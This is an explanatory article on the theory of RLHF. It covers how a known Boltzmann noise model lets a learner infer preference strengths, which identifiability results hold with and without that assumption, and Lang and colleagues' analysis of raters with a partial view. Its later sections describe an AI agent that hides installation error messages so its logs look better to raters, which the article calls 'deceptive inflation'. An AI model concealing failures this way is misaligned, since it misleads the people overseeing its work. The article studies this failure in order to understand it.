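# Exact Preference Inference Under a Known Noise Model: How Generous the Assumption Is and What Follows Without It

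## How RLHF infers preferences from choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. It suits goals that people recognise when they see them but cannot easily write down as a rule, such as a clear and tactful reply. People make mistakes when they compare outputs, so a theory of RLHF needs a noise model, which is an assumption about how the chance of a wrong choice depends on the options. Many theorists make the very strong assumption that people err with exactly known probabilities. A learner (the algorithm that draws conclusions from the answers) can then work out both which output a person prefers and by how much. Researchers disagree about the value of that assumption, and much of the disagreement is about one short formula.

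### From comparisons to a trained system

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides the usual recipe into three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions, since a raw model only continues the text it is given. Next, they collect comparisons, in which a rater reads a prompt with two or more responses and marks the better one. They use these comparisons to train a reward model, usually a further-trained copy of the same language model, that scores a response's quality with a single number. Finally, the language model generates many responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT established this version in 2022, though researchers had earlier applied the same idea to control problems.

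Raters often record more than a choice. In Anthropic's early work, they rated each pair on an eight-point scale from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. But Lambert notes that the developers reduced each rating to a binary signal, which response won, before training the reward model. Any information about strength of preference then has to come from another source, which in the standard theory is how consistently people choose.

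By 2026, comparisons are one of several ingredients in post-training. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) describe a shift from the single pipeline of 2022 to recipes that train many specialist models and merge them into one. Companies still pay people for such judgements. Anthropic lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, and Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that hundreds of OpenAI contractors review real prompts and rate sets of ChatGPT responses.

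### The formula and its inverse

A trajectory is one complete course of events, such as the sequence of states a cleaning robot passes through on its round or a chatbot's full response. Its return, written G, is its total value to the person whose preferences the learner is trying to find. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AI Deceives You*, compute the return by adding up a reward for each state, with an optional discount on later ones. A policy is the rule by which the AI system chooses its actions. Both the policy and the world can involve chance, so theorists judge a policy by its average return over the trajectories it produces.

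The choice probability of A over B is the long-run share of times a rater picks A when the same pair comes up again and again. A Boltzmann-rational rater has the choice probability

P(A over B) = σ(β(G(A) − G(B))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at x = 0. The rater therefore chooses each of two equally valuable trajectories half the time, and chooses the better one more often as the difference in value grows. For pairs, this is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Any curve that, like σ, turns a difference in value into a choice probability is called a link function.

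The inverse temperature β sets how reliably the rater picks the better trajectory. When two trajectories differ in return by 1, the rater picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1, 95% at β = 3, and 52% at β = 0.1, which is barely better than chance.

Because σ never flattens out or turns back, each choice probability belongs to exactly one difference in return, and the formula runs backwards. Write P for P(A over B). The odds of A, P/(1 − P), equal e^(β(G(A) − G(B))). Taking the natural logarithm and dividing by β gives

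G(A) − G(B) = (1/β) ln(P/(1 − P)).

Suppose β = 1, and a rater picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 60% of the time.

| Pair | Share of choices | Odds | Difference in return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 80% | 4 to 1 | ln 4 = 1.386 |
| B over C | 60% | 1.5 to 1 | ln 1.5 = 0.405 |
| A over C (predicted) | 6 in 7, or 85.7% | 6 to 1 | ln 6 = 1.792 |

Although the rater has never compared A and C, the model predicts that the rater would choose A six times in seven, because differences in return add and the odds therefore multiply. A rater who chose A only 70% of the time in the long run would not fit the model.

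In the example, the learner also finds that the gap between A and B is about 3.4 times the gap between B and C. The relative size of such gaps is cardinal information, which the learner cannot get from the ordinal ranking A, B, C alone. It matters when an AI system faces uncertain outcomes. For example, a policy that yields A with probability p and C otherwise has a higher average return than a policy that always yields B once p exceeds 0.405/1.792, or about 23%, and calculating that threshold requires the sizes of the gaps.

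The learner cannot determine the absolute level of the returns from any number of comparisons, because adding the same constant to every return leaves the differences between them unchanged. This does not affect which policy is best, since the constant shifts every policy's average return equally.

Developers fit the reward model by minimising a penalty, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as the average of −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), where r is the reward model's score. For a pair that splits 80 to 20 in favour of A, the penalty is lowest where σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.8, which is again a gap of 1.386. Fitting a flexible enough reward model to enough data therefore gives the same result as the inversion, and developers don't have to show a rater one pair thousands of times and take logarithms. The penalty has no β, which in effect sets it to 1.

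### What "exactly known error rates" takes for granted

The phrase covers at least five separate claims about raters and data, and any of them can fail while the others hold.

1. The learner knows the link function. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, observes that methods for fitting AI systems to preference data typically take this for granted, and warns that a wrong link can bias the rewards they infer. The logistic curve is one option among many. If the true curve came from the normal distribution, the same shares of 80% and 60% would mean differences of 0.842 and 0.253 on that curve's own scale. The ratio between them would be 3.3 instead of 3.4, and A would beat C 86.3% of the time. That is a small change, though these shares sit in the middle of the curve, where the two shapes are much alike.

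2. The learner knows β, and β is the same for every pair. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model from a broader one in which quality scores are uncertain. The derivation needs the difference between two scores to follow a logistic distribution, and it also needs the scale of that distribution to be exactly one, which amounts to fixing β. A wrong β that applies everywhere is a mild error: if the true value is 2, every difference halves and the order of the policies survives. Variation between pairs does more damage. If B and C are hard to tell apart, so that β is 0.5 for them and 1 for A and B, the gap between B and C becomes 0.811, and the 3.4 falls to 1.7. Raters can differ from one another too. A pooled share of 80% may come from people who each pick A four times in five, or from a group in which three fifths always pick A and the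 rest toss a coin.

3. Errors depend only on the difference in return. Two long legal memos and two one-line jokes must produce the same share of mistakes if the gap in value is the same. Lambert describes several habits of raters that do not fit, among them a weakness for longer answers and a tendency to let the opening words decide. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A because a different quality decides each comparison. No assignment of returns can produce a cycle. (Raters who see only part of a trajectory raise a further difficulty, the one that Lang and colleagues study.)

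4. Choices are independent of one another. A rater's answer on one pair must not shift because the previous pair was excellent, or because it is late in the day, and raters must not copy each other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts this on its own list of Bradley–Terry assumptions, as the absence of "annotator effects", and describes the list as "often violated in practice".

5. People answer every pair without limit. A choice probability is a long-run share, and a finite sample only estimates it. If 80 of 100 independent answers favour A, a standard 95% interval for the true share runs from about 71% to 87%, which puts the difference in return anywhere between 0.9 and 1.9. Real datasets are far thinner than the theory asks for. Lambert calls preference data sparse relative to the complexity of what it has to represent, and puts the price of a smaller contract with a data vendor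 at around $500,000.

When all five hold, the learner has exact recovery, meaning it can compute every trajectory's return, up to the added constant, from the choice probabilities alone.

### The exchange that raised the question

In a June 2024 episode of the AI-safety podcast AXRP, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Filan questioned Emmons about *When Your AI Deceives You*, a paper co-written by Emmons, who was then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley. The paper proves that RLHF can go wrong when raters see only part of what the AI system does. Filan asked why the paper also models the raters as Boltzmann-rational if their partial view already represents their limitations.

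Emmons answered that the two assumptions do different work. Partial observation covers which facts a rater takes into account at all, and the noise shows how much the rater cares about them. From a rater who picks A 80% of the time, Emmons said, a learner can infer "exactly how much more they prefer A to B". (Emmons also spoke of learning the "exact ratio" of A to B. Strictly, the formula yields a difference in return. The ratio of 4 to 1 in the example is the ratio of the odds.)

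Filan found it "a very strange assumption" that the exact strength of a preference can be inferred from the exact rate of error. The Boltzmann model is appealing because it captures the idea that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but of this exact version Filan said, "I'm not sure that I believe that." Filan also saw that the paper might not need the assumption to be believed, because it gives the learner the rater's full preferences and the paper then shows that problems can remain. Emmons called this reading "spot on" and recalled that the paper had at one point described the assumption as generous. Filan added that people's choices between lotteries, meaning chances of one trajectory or another, might reveal the same information under weaker assumptions.

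Filan and Emmons treat the assumption of a known noise model as generous to the learner, which makes any failure that persists under it more informative. Critics object that the method assumes what it is meant to infer, because the strength of a preference comes from the curve the theorist picked. Others argue that an approximate noise model is enough in practice, since a learner can often find a good policy without knowing exact preference strengths.

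Most of the critics, and most of those who would settle for an approximation, were not replying to Filan and Emmons. Mindermann and Armstrong published in 2018, before the interview. Lang and colleagues cite them for the point that a learner cannot infer both people's values and how they choose without further assumptions. Kallus's work and *Sign-SZPO* (2025) came after the interview, but their methods for an unknown link function address a much older technical problem in preference learning.

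## What exactly known error rates reveal

When a rater always picks the better of two trajectories, a learner finds out only which one is better, because the choice probability is 100% whether the gap in return is 0.1 or 1,000. If a Boltzmann-rational rater with β = 1 picks A over B 80% of the time, the learner can infer both that A is better and that the gap is 1.386. The rater who makes mistakes is therefore more informative, which Filan called "a wild result" in the AXRP interview.

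### Why errors can be informative

The extra information exists because a Boltzmann-rational rater's error rate depends on how much better one option is than the other. Suppose instead that a bored rater gives the wrong answer on one pair in five, whatever the pair. The rater then picks the better option 80% of the time in every pair, so the learner can infer only the order. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that many kinds of noise, unlike Boltzmann noise, carry no information about the size of a preference.

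A single answer contains very little of this information, and *ResponseRank* (2025) describes ordinary preference labels as mainly ordinal. The number of answers a learner needs depends on how often the rater errs. Fisher information measures how much one answer helps to estimate an unknown quantity, and for a gap in return it is β²P(1 − P). For a gap of 1, this is highest near β = 2.4, where the rater is wrong about 8% of the time. At β = 10 the rater errs about once in 22,000 comparisons, so a hundred answers will almost certainly be unanimous and leave the size of the gap very uncertain. At β = 0.1 the rater is nearly guessing, and the learner needs about 175 times as many answers as at β = 2.4 to estimate the gap equally well.

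When a learner can choose whom to ask, the most reliable person may be a poor choice. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) analysed a learner that chooses among raters with different levels of rationality. They found that it often learns more by asking the less rational ones.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found a similar effect when a learner watches people act instead of asking them to compare options. They simulated people with various biases in 20 small random environments, with 64 possible reward functions in each, and gave the learner the correct model of each person. For every type of bias except a distorted sense of gains and losses, there was at least one setting at which the learner did better than it did with a perfectly rational person. In one of their examples, a far-sighted driver near slower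 traffic merges in the same way however much they value speed. A short-sighted driver tries to overtake if they care about speed and stays in lane if they don't, so the behaviour reveals the preference. These gains depend on a correct model. When the learner treated a systematically biased person as merely noisy, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess.

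### Why the size of a gap matters

Two people both rank three trajectories in the order A, B, C. The returns are 10, 9 and 0 for the first person, and 10, 1 and 0 for the second. An AI system can either bring about B for certain or toss a fair coin that leads to A or C. The coin flip has an average return of 5 for both people, so the first is better off with B, which is worth 9 to them, and the second with the coin flip, because B is worth only 1 to them.

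If both people are perfect raters, they give identical answers about every pair, so a learner trained only on those answers will serve one of them badly. If they are Boltzmann-rational with β = 0.2, their answers differ.

| | Returns 10, 9, 0 | Returns 10, 1, 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picks A over B | 55% | 86% |
| Picks B over C | 86% | 55% |
| Picks A over C | 88% | 88% |
| Better action | B for certain | Coin flip |

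Order would be enough if the rater compared complete trajectories and the AI system could bring about whichever one it wanted for certain.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses nearly the same example in a proof. A safe action earns 0, and a risky one has an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. The risky action is better than the safe one if the prize is 11 but worse if it is 9. A perfect rater ranks the three outcomes the same way in both cases, so no number of error-free comparisons can identify the better action.

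The second counterexample involves no chance and relies on the fact that raters often judge short segments of behaviour. Suppose that leaving a building by the nearest door carries a penalty of 10, and that another route takes two steps. The two-step route is better if each step carries a penalty of 4, for a total of 8, and worse if each carries a penalty of 6, for a total of 12. But in both cases, a perfect rater who compares single steps prefers either of those steps to the nearest door.

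For a chatbot, the trade-off may be between prompts. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) considers two policies, one better on a first prompt and the other better on a second. Two people can agree on the better response to each prompt and still want different policies, because one cares more about the first prompt, perhaps a medical question, and the other cares more about the second, perhaps a request for a poem. Their ordinal answers are identical, so no method that uses only those answers can pick the preferred policy for both.

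### What each kind of comparison determines

Skalse and colleagues work out how much a learner could discover from unlimited data of several kinds. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an AI system moves between a finite number of states and earns a reward for each move. Each reward is multiplied by a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, for every move that comes before it. A learner can't tell apart two reward functions that would produce the same data, so the theorems describe which changes to the reward function leave the data unchanged.

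Most of the results involve potential shaping, which assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Suppose a cleaning robot works in a house where the kitchen has a potential of 10, every other room has a potential of 0, and γ = 0.9. The robot gains an extra 9 for entering the kitchen. If it leaves on the next move, it loses 10, which the extra step of discounting reduces to 9, so the two cancel. Over a complete trajectory, all the added terms cancel except the potential of the starting state. If all possible starting states have the same potential, every return shifts by the same constant, and no comparison between complete trajectories changes.

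The table shows what the theorems leave undetermined about returns. It omits the rewards for moves that never occur, which no comparison can determine. These unknown rewards matter only when someone uses the learned reward in a new environment where those moves are possible.

| Theorem | What the rater compares | Errors | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.8 | Fragments of trajectories | Boltzmann, known β | Nothing |
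| 3.9 | Complete trajectories | Boltzmann, known β | An added constant |
| 3.10 | Fragments of trajectories | None | At least the scale, and sometimes much more |
| 3.11 | Complete trajectories | None | At least a scale and a constant |
| 3.12 | Lotteries over complete trajectories | None | A scale and a constant |

The proof of Theorem 3.8 uses the inversion formula again. The rater compares a single move with an empty fragment, in which nothing happens and the return is zero, so the difference in return is the reward for the move. The empty fragment sets the zero point, which leaves no unknown constant. A real rater would have to judge whether a move is better than nothing happening, which is an odd question when the move is half a sentence from a chatbot.

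Theorem 3.9 is closer to ordinary RLHF because the rater compares complete trajectories. The learner recovers the reward function exactly, up to potential shaping with equal starting credits. This is a strong result because, by Theorem 3.7, a learner that could read off the return of every trajectory as a number would gain only the constant that comparisons leave undetermined.

Theorem 3.10 concerns error-free comparisons of fragments. Whether the order they give also reveals the relative size of rewards depends on the environment, and Skalse and colleagues give two extreme cases. In one, an AI system can repeat either of two actions forever, with rewards of 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice earns 1 + γ, the same as taking the second once, so a perfect rater is indifferent between them, and that indifference fixes the ratio of the rewards. In the other case, a single move earns a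 positive reward and nothing afterwards earns anything. The rater's order then shows that the reward is positive but not how large it is.

Theorem 3.11, on error-free comparisons of complete trajectories, gives only a lower bound on the ambiguity that remains, and Skalse and colleagues note that some environments leave more. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) helps explain when. If a perfect rater could rank every conceivable trajectory, including those the environment rules out, the ranking would fix the returns up to a scale and a constant, at least for discount rates of 0.5 or more, because the trajectories share so many moves that their order constrains the sizes of the returns. A ranking of only the possible trajectories may not do this, and in a tree-shaped environment, where paths that separate never meet again, it fixes only the order of the returns. Text generation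 has this shape because the state is the whole text so far. A perfect rater's choices between chatbot responses would therefore reveal how the responses rank, but not how much better one is than another.

Theorem 3.12 applies a classic result, published by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, to lotteries, in which the rater chooses between chances of different trajectories. Suppose the rater can have B for certain, or A with probability p and C otherwise. If A, B and C have returns of 10, 9 and 0, the rater switches from B to the lottery when p passes 90%. If B's return is 1 instead, the rater switches at 10%. The switching point shows how far B's return lies along the way from C's to A's, even if the rater never makes a mistake.

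### What the Boltzmann results depend on

Skalse and colleagues warn that their Boltzmann results "rely very heavily on the precise structure of the decision noise" and on infinite data. They also doubt that real data ever fit the assumed process perfectly. They leave the consequences of misspecification, where the assumed human model doesn't match real people, to later work.

The results also depend on which pairs the rater sees. Knox and colleagues point out that raters usually compare segments of equal length. Adding the same constant to the reward for every move then changes both segments' totals equally, so no choice probability changes, even with ideal Boltzmann noise. But the constant can reverse the best policy if the AI system can end its task early. For example, a robot that loses a point for every step hurries to its goal. If two points are added to every step, it gains a point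 each time and stays away from the goal for as long as it can. Theorem 3.8 avoids this problem because its raters also compare segments of different lengths.

Knowing the value of β matters less than it seems to. A β shared by every pair only rescales the differences in return, so a learner that knows the noise is logistic but does not know β can still recover the returns up to a positive scale factor and an additive constant. Under Theorem 3.12, lottery preferences determine the returns to exactly the same extent. Knox and colleagues likewise treat the temperature (the inverse of β) as interchangeable with the scale of the reward.

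The scale matters only when the learner adds the returns to something else, such as another person's returns or a second term in the training objective. The strong part of the assumption is that one known curve, with one β, applies to every pair.

### Uncertain decisions

In the interview, Emmons credited the finding about informative errors to his Berkeley colleague Cassidy Laidlaw, whereas Filan remembered it from the paper by Skalse and colleagues. Filan's memory fits the theorem better. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) proves a related result about a different kind of uncertainty. In its main model, people are unsure about the facts rather than choosing at random, and their decisions reveal how they weigh the possible mistakes.

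One of their examples is an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let q be the probability, given the test results, that the patient is having one. Treating a healthy patient has a loss of c and failing to treat a sick one has a loss of 1 − c, scaled so that the two add up to 1. The expected loss is c(1 − q) for treating and (1 − c)q for doing nothing. Treating is at least as good exactly when q ≥ c, so the doctor's threshold for treatment is c, the number the learner wants to find. A doctor who treats whenever the probability is at least 10% has c = 0.1 and considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

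If the tests were always conclusive, q would be either 0 or 1, and every doctor who prefers right decisions to wrong ones would act identically. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no algorithm could then estimate c reliably from any number of decisions. When some cases are uncertain, an algorithm needs at most ln(2/δ)/(p_c ε) decisions to estimate c to within ε with probability 1 − δ, where p_c measures how common cases near the threshold are. If the probabilities q are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that p_c = 1, about 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, about 740 are enough. Laidlaw and Russell also show that no algorithm can reduce the number of decisions needed by more than a constant factor.

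The method can also handle some systematic errors. Suppose the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. A learner given this information can recalculate the probabilities from those two measurements and find the threshold as before. Without being told which measurements the doctor ignores, it can still recover c under a further technical condition, though it may need far more decisions. Laidlaw and Russell contrast this with Boltzmann models, which treat errors as random and cannot represent a person who is consistently wrong in one direction.

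This setting differs considerably from RLHF. A rater who compares two trajectories chooses between outcomes that are already determined, while the doctor chooses between gambles that may turn out well or badly. Laidlaw and Russell describe such decisions as a natural series of choices between lotteries, so their result belongs with Theorem 3.12 rather than the Boltzmann theorems. Their learner also has only one number to find, while a reward function may contain thousands.

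To infer that number, the learner needs the true probability behind each decision instead of a noise model, and it needs the person to minimise expected cost using that same probability. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that the true probabilities are rarely available and that people often depart from expected-utility theory. Mistaken beliefs alone are enough to make the inference wrong. If a doctor starts treating when the risk seems to be 15%, but the true risk in those cases is 10%, the learner will infer that the doctor considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, when the real figure is less than six.

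## The case that the assumption is generous

RLHF can produce a bad policy because the learner had too few answers or a wrong estimate of how often people make mistakes. More data or a better noise model might fix such failures. Lang and colleagues rule out both causes by granting the learner unlimited answers, the true link function and the true β. If RLHF still fails under these conditions, the cause must be something other than the noise or the learner's ignorance of it.

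They do not claim that people are Boltzmann-rational. They call the assumption "false in practice" but also "optimistic", and they expect real problems to be at least as bad as those in their model. (The word "generous", which Emmons remembered from a draft, appears in an appendix of the published version, where it describes a rater who reasons perfectly from the evidence.)

A learner that knows the noise model can do everything a less informed learner can, because it can ignore what it knows. So if a rater's answers don't settle a question for the better-informed learner, they don't settle it for the other one either. The claim about real problems goes further and is an expectation, not a theorem, since real raters may also make other kinds of errors. Whether the results hold for those errors is a separate question. Noise should still be treated separately from limited sight, because random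 mistakes average out over enough answers, but a rater who can't see a failure misses it every time.

### What RLHF learns from a partial view

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recalls an early case in which people judged videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators believed it was holding the ball and approved. Users can be similarly mistaken about what a chatbot did when it browses the web or runs commands, because they see the result and little of the work behind it.

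In the model of Lang and colleagues, the AI system sees the full state of the world at every step, and the rater sees only an observation. From a complete sequence of observations o, the rater forms a belief, written B, which gives a probability B(s | o) to each trajectory s that might lie behind it. The rater then values o at its expected return:

V(o) = the sum of B(s | o) × G(s) over all trajectories s.

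Suppose a log file could come from a trajectory worth 10 or from one worth −5, and the rater gives the first a probability of 90%. The rater values the log at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5, whichever trajectory produced it.

When the rater compares two observations, the noise is Boltzmann noise as before, except that it now depends on these valuations:

P(o over o′) = σ(β(V(o) − V(o′))).

Standard RLHF has no place for B. The learner has the full trajectories s and s′ behind the two observations, and it treats the rater's choice as a choice between those. Applying the inversion formula, it infers

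G̃(s) − G̃(s′) = (1/β) ln(P/(1 − P)) = V(O(s)) − V(O(s′)),

where O(s) is the observation that s produces. Holding s′ fixed and varying s gives an inferred return for every trajectory. Up to the usual constant, it is

G_obs(s) = V(O(s)).

Neither β nor the logistic curve appears in this result. The learner has removed the noise exactly and has the same numbers it would have had if the rater had written down V for every observation. In their later paper, Lang and Forré skip the comparisons for most of the theory and assume the learner receives those numbers directly.

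The reinforcement learning step then looks for a policy π that maximizes J_obs(π), the average of G_obs over the trajectories that π produces. But the rater wants a high J(π), the average of the true return G. RLHF therefore favours policies that look good on average to someone with the rater's view and beliefs.

This derivation requires each state to always produce the same observation. If observations are random, the choice probability for two trajectories is an average over several points on the logistic curve, and taking its logarithm no longer isolates V. In the derivation, the learner can also assign any return to any trajectory, instead of computing returns from state rewards. The conclusion also applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, because DPO fits the same choices.

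Lang and colleagues also give an example, shown here with numbers filled in, in which the rater may err in any way at all. An AI system has three actions. The first leads to an outcome worth 0 and the second to an outcome worth 5. The third leads to an outcome worth 10 nine times in ten and to the first outcome otherwise, so it is the best action, with an average of 9. But the outcomes worth 5 and 10 look identical to the rater, so the learner gives them the same score. If that score is higher than the first outcome's, RLHF favours the second action, which earns it every time instead of nine times in ten. If it is lower, RLHF favours the first action. If the scores tie, RLHF favours none of the actions. RLHF therefore never favours the third action, whatever errors the rater makes.

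### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A rater with a partial view can value a trajectory too highly or not highly enough. The overestimation error and the underestimation error of a trajectory s are

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)) and E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)).

At least one of them is always zero. Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) are their averages over the trajectories that a policy π produces. Lang and colleagues use these averages to define two kinds of failure, both relative to a truly optimal policy π*:

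- A policy π shows *deceptive inflation* if Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π*) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π*). The rater overestimates it more than the best policy, and it looks better than the best policy.
- A policy π shows *overjustification* if Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π*) and J(π) < J(π*). The rater underestimates it less than the best policy, and it is in fact worse.

Emmons explained deceptive inflation and overjustification to Filan using the example of a child who has to clean the house but would rather play. Sweeping the dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation. Overjustification is carrying the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents, who are trying to watch television, can see the cleaning. The parents' beliefs become more accurate, but the cleaning takes longer and the child gets in their way.

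Neither definition refers to intentions. Emmons had in mind a system that finds by trial and error what earns approval, without a model of the rater's mind. Filan pointed out that using the best policy as the baseline has an odd consequence. An AI system that gives people false beliefs does not count as deceptive if the best policy would mislead them more. Emmons said the group had considered letting people choose their own reference policy but decided this gave too much freedom, since a different reference can change what the definitions mean.

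Theorem 4.5 connects the definitions to RLHF, assuming that each state always produces the same observation. Let π* be a policy that is truly optimal but does not maximise J_obs, and let π_obs be a policy that maximises J_obs but is not truly optimal. Then π_obs shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

The proof is short. For every trajectory, E⁺ − E⁻ = G_obs − G, because whichever error is not zero equals the size of the gap. Averaging over a policy's trajectories gives

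Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

Going from π* to π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so J_obs − J rises. Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ must rise by the same amount, so Ē⁺ rises, Ē⁻ falls, or both. If Ē⁺ rises, the result is deceptive inflation, because J_obs rises too. If Ē⁻ falls, the result is overjustification, because J falls too.

The theorem classifies the mistakes that a partial view can cause, and it uses the noise model only to get from choices to G_obs. It does not predict how often RLHF picks the wrong policy or how bad the mistake is, since both depend on the task and the rater's beliefs. Emmons told Filan that the same trade-off should arise in any process that maximises how good people believe the world to be, not just RLHF.

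### Two software installations

The main example in Lang and colleagues is an AI agent that installs software while the rater reads the log. The agent first installs the drivers for a graphics card, which is worth 1. It can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on such cards. Success has probability p and is worth 10, while failure is worth −5. The agent can discard any error message by adding a few characters to the command. A hidden failure is worth −(5 + r), where r measures how much the rater dislikes the concealment. A successful installation shows up in the log whether or not the agent discards error messages.

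A log that mentions only the drivers has two possible explanations. The agent may have stopped after the drivers, for a total of 1, or tried CUDA, failed and hidden the error, for a total of −4 − r. If the rater assigns probability p_hide to the second explanation, the rater values this log at 1 − p_hide(5 + r).

With p = 0.5, r = 1 and p_hide = 0.5, the three sensible policies compare as follows.

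| After installing the drivers | True average, J | Apparent average, J_obs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the policy that hides errors. The installation fails half the time, and when it does, the rater values the silent log at −2 although the true total is −5. The average overestimation error is therefore 1.5, compared with zero for honest logging, so the policy shows deceptive inflation.

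The point at which hiding stops paying follows from comparing two logs. An error message lowers the rater's valuation by 5, and silence lowers it by p_hide(5 + r). Hiding looks better as long as the second number is smaller, which means as long as

p_hide < 5/(5 + r).

For r = 1, RLHF stops rewarding the trick only when the rater is at least 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure. This threshold falls to 50% for r = 5 and 20% for r = 20. A strong dislike of concealment therefore makes the rater harder to fool, but it also increases the loss when the rater is fooled. With r = 20 and p_hide = 10%, RLHF still selects the hiding policy, and the true average drops from 3.5 to −6.5. When Lang and colleagues trained reward models on this problem with p = 0.5 and varied r and p_hide, the learned behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts.

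The example also shows why Theorem 4.5 excludes a truly optimal policy that maximises J_obs. At the threshold, hiding and logging look equally good. The rater overestimates the hiding policy, but that policy meets neither definition because it doesn't look better than logging.

Making the rater more suspicious does not always solve the problem. If CUDA succeeds less than a third of the time, the best policy is to stop after the drivers. But at every level of suspicion, hiding errors looks better than stopping, because it occasionally produces a visible success and otherwise produces the same log, so RLHF never picks the best policy. Take p = 0.1, r = 1 and a very suspicious rater with p_hide = 0.9. Stopping is worth 1 but appears to be worth −4.4, since the rater interprets the silence as a cover-up. Hiding errors appears to be worth −2.86. Trying CUDA with full logging appears to be worth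 −2.5, which is its true value. RLHF therefore picks full logging, which is overjustification, since the attempt will probably fail and its only advantage is that an admitted failure looks better to the rater than silence.

In the second example, the agent installs Python and can then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the NumPy installation prints a message only if it fails. A verbose setting also reports success, but produces long output that the rater dislikes. Counting from when Python is installed, success is worth 5, failure is worth −1, and the long output reduces the value of a success by r. A log that shows only Python could mean that NumPy installed silently or that the agent never tried to install it. The rater assigns the first explanation probability p_default. The next table uses p = 0.5 and r = 1.

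| After installing Python | True average | Apparent average, p_default = 90% | Apparent average, p_default = 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Try NumPy, default setting | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Try NumPy, verbose setting | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

RLHF picks the agent that does nothing when the rater is trusting, because the rater credits it with a silent success, and picks the verbose setting when the rater is suspicious. The switch comes at p_default = 30%. RLHF never picks the default setting, which is the best one, at any level of trust, because a silent success looks the same as stopping and the attempt also risks a visible failure. The trusting case meets both definitions, since the rater overestimates the idle agent by 4.5 and no longer underestimates anything, whereas the best policy has an underestimation error of 0.25. Here too, the training experiments matched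 the predicted switch, except in four settings where the agent used verbose logging although the theory predicted that it would stop.

Filan suggested that overjustification is a downside of being on guard against deception. Emmons agreed that it can be, and said that he and his co-authors had also thought about raters who choose their beliefs strategically to get better behaviour. This would work in the CUDA example with p = 0.5, where a rater with r = 1 could adopt a suspicion above 83%, but not in the NumPy example, where the rater has no belief to choose.

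Accurate beliefs would help if the rater could adjust them to each policy. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs(π) = J(π) when the rater knows the policy π and reasons perfectly about what it does. A rater who knew that the agent always hides errors would read the silent log as a failure, value it at −5, and get the correct average of 3 for the hiding policy. But Lang and colleagues describe this case as unrealistic. Raters give their answers before training has finished, and they apply the same beliefs to logs that many different policies could have produced.

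### A learner that also knows what the rater believes

The learner in Theorem 4.5 knows exactly how the rater errs but wrongly assumes that the rater sees everything, so a sceptic could object that its failure is hardly surprising. Lang and colleagues therefore give the learner B as well.

Knowing about a fault in what the rater sees can greatly change what a learner infers. Emmons asked Filan to imagine a screen that swaps red and blue. If the rater likes red, a learner that ignores the fault concludes from the rater's choices that the rater likes blue, while a learner that knows about it correctly concludes that the rater likes red.

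The general case takes some linear algebra. B can be written as a matrix with a row for each observation and a column for each trajectory, so that V = B·G. From the choices, the learner recovers V up to a constant, and it then has to work back from V to G. By Theorem 5.2, a return function G̃ fits all the rater's choice probabilities exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ meets two conditions. First, G′ must lie in the kernel of B, which means that for every observation its average under the rater's belief is zero. Second, it must lie in the image of Γ, the matrix that turns rewards for states into returns for trajectories, which means that some assignment of rewards to states could produce it. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such G′ the *ambiguity*.

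The proof inverts the logistic curve. If G̃ and G give the same choice probabilities, they give the same differences in V, so B·G̃ and B·G differ only by a constant c. The rest of the difference between G̃ and G must then average to zero under each of the rater's beliefs. Conversely, adding something that always averages to zero changes no valuation and therefore no choice.

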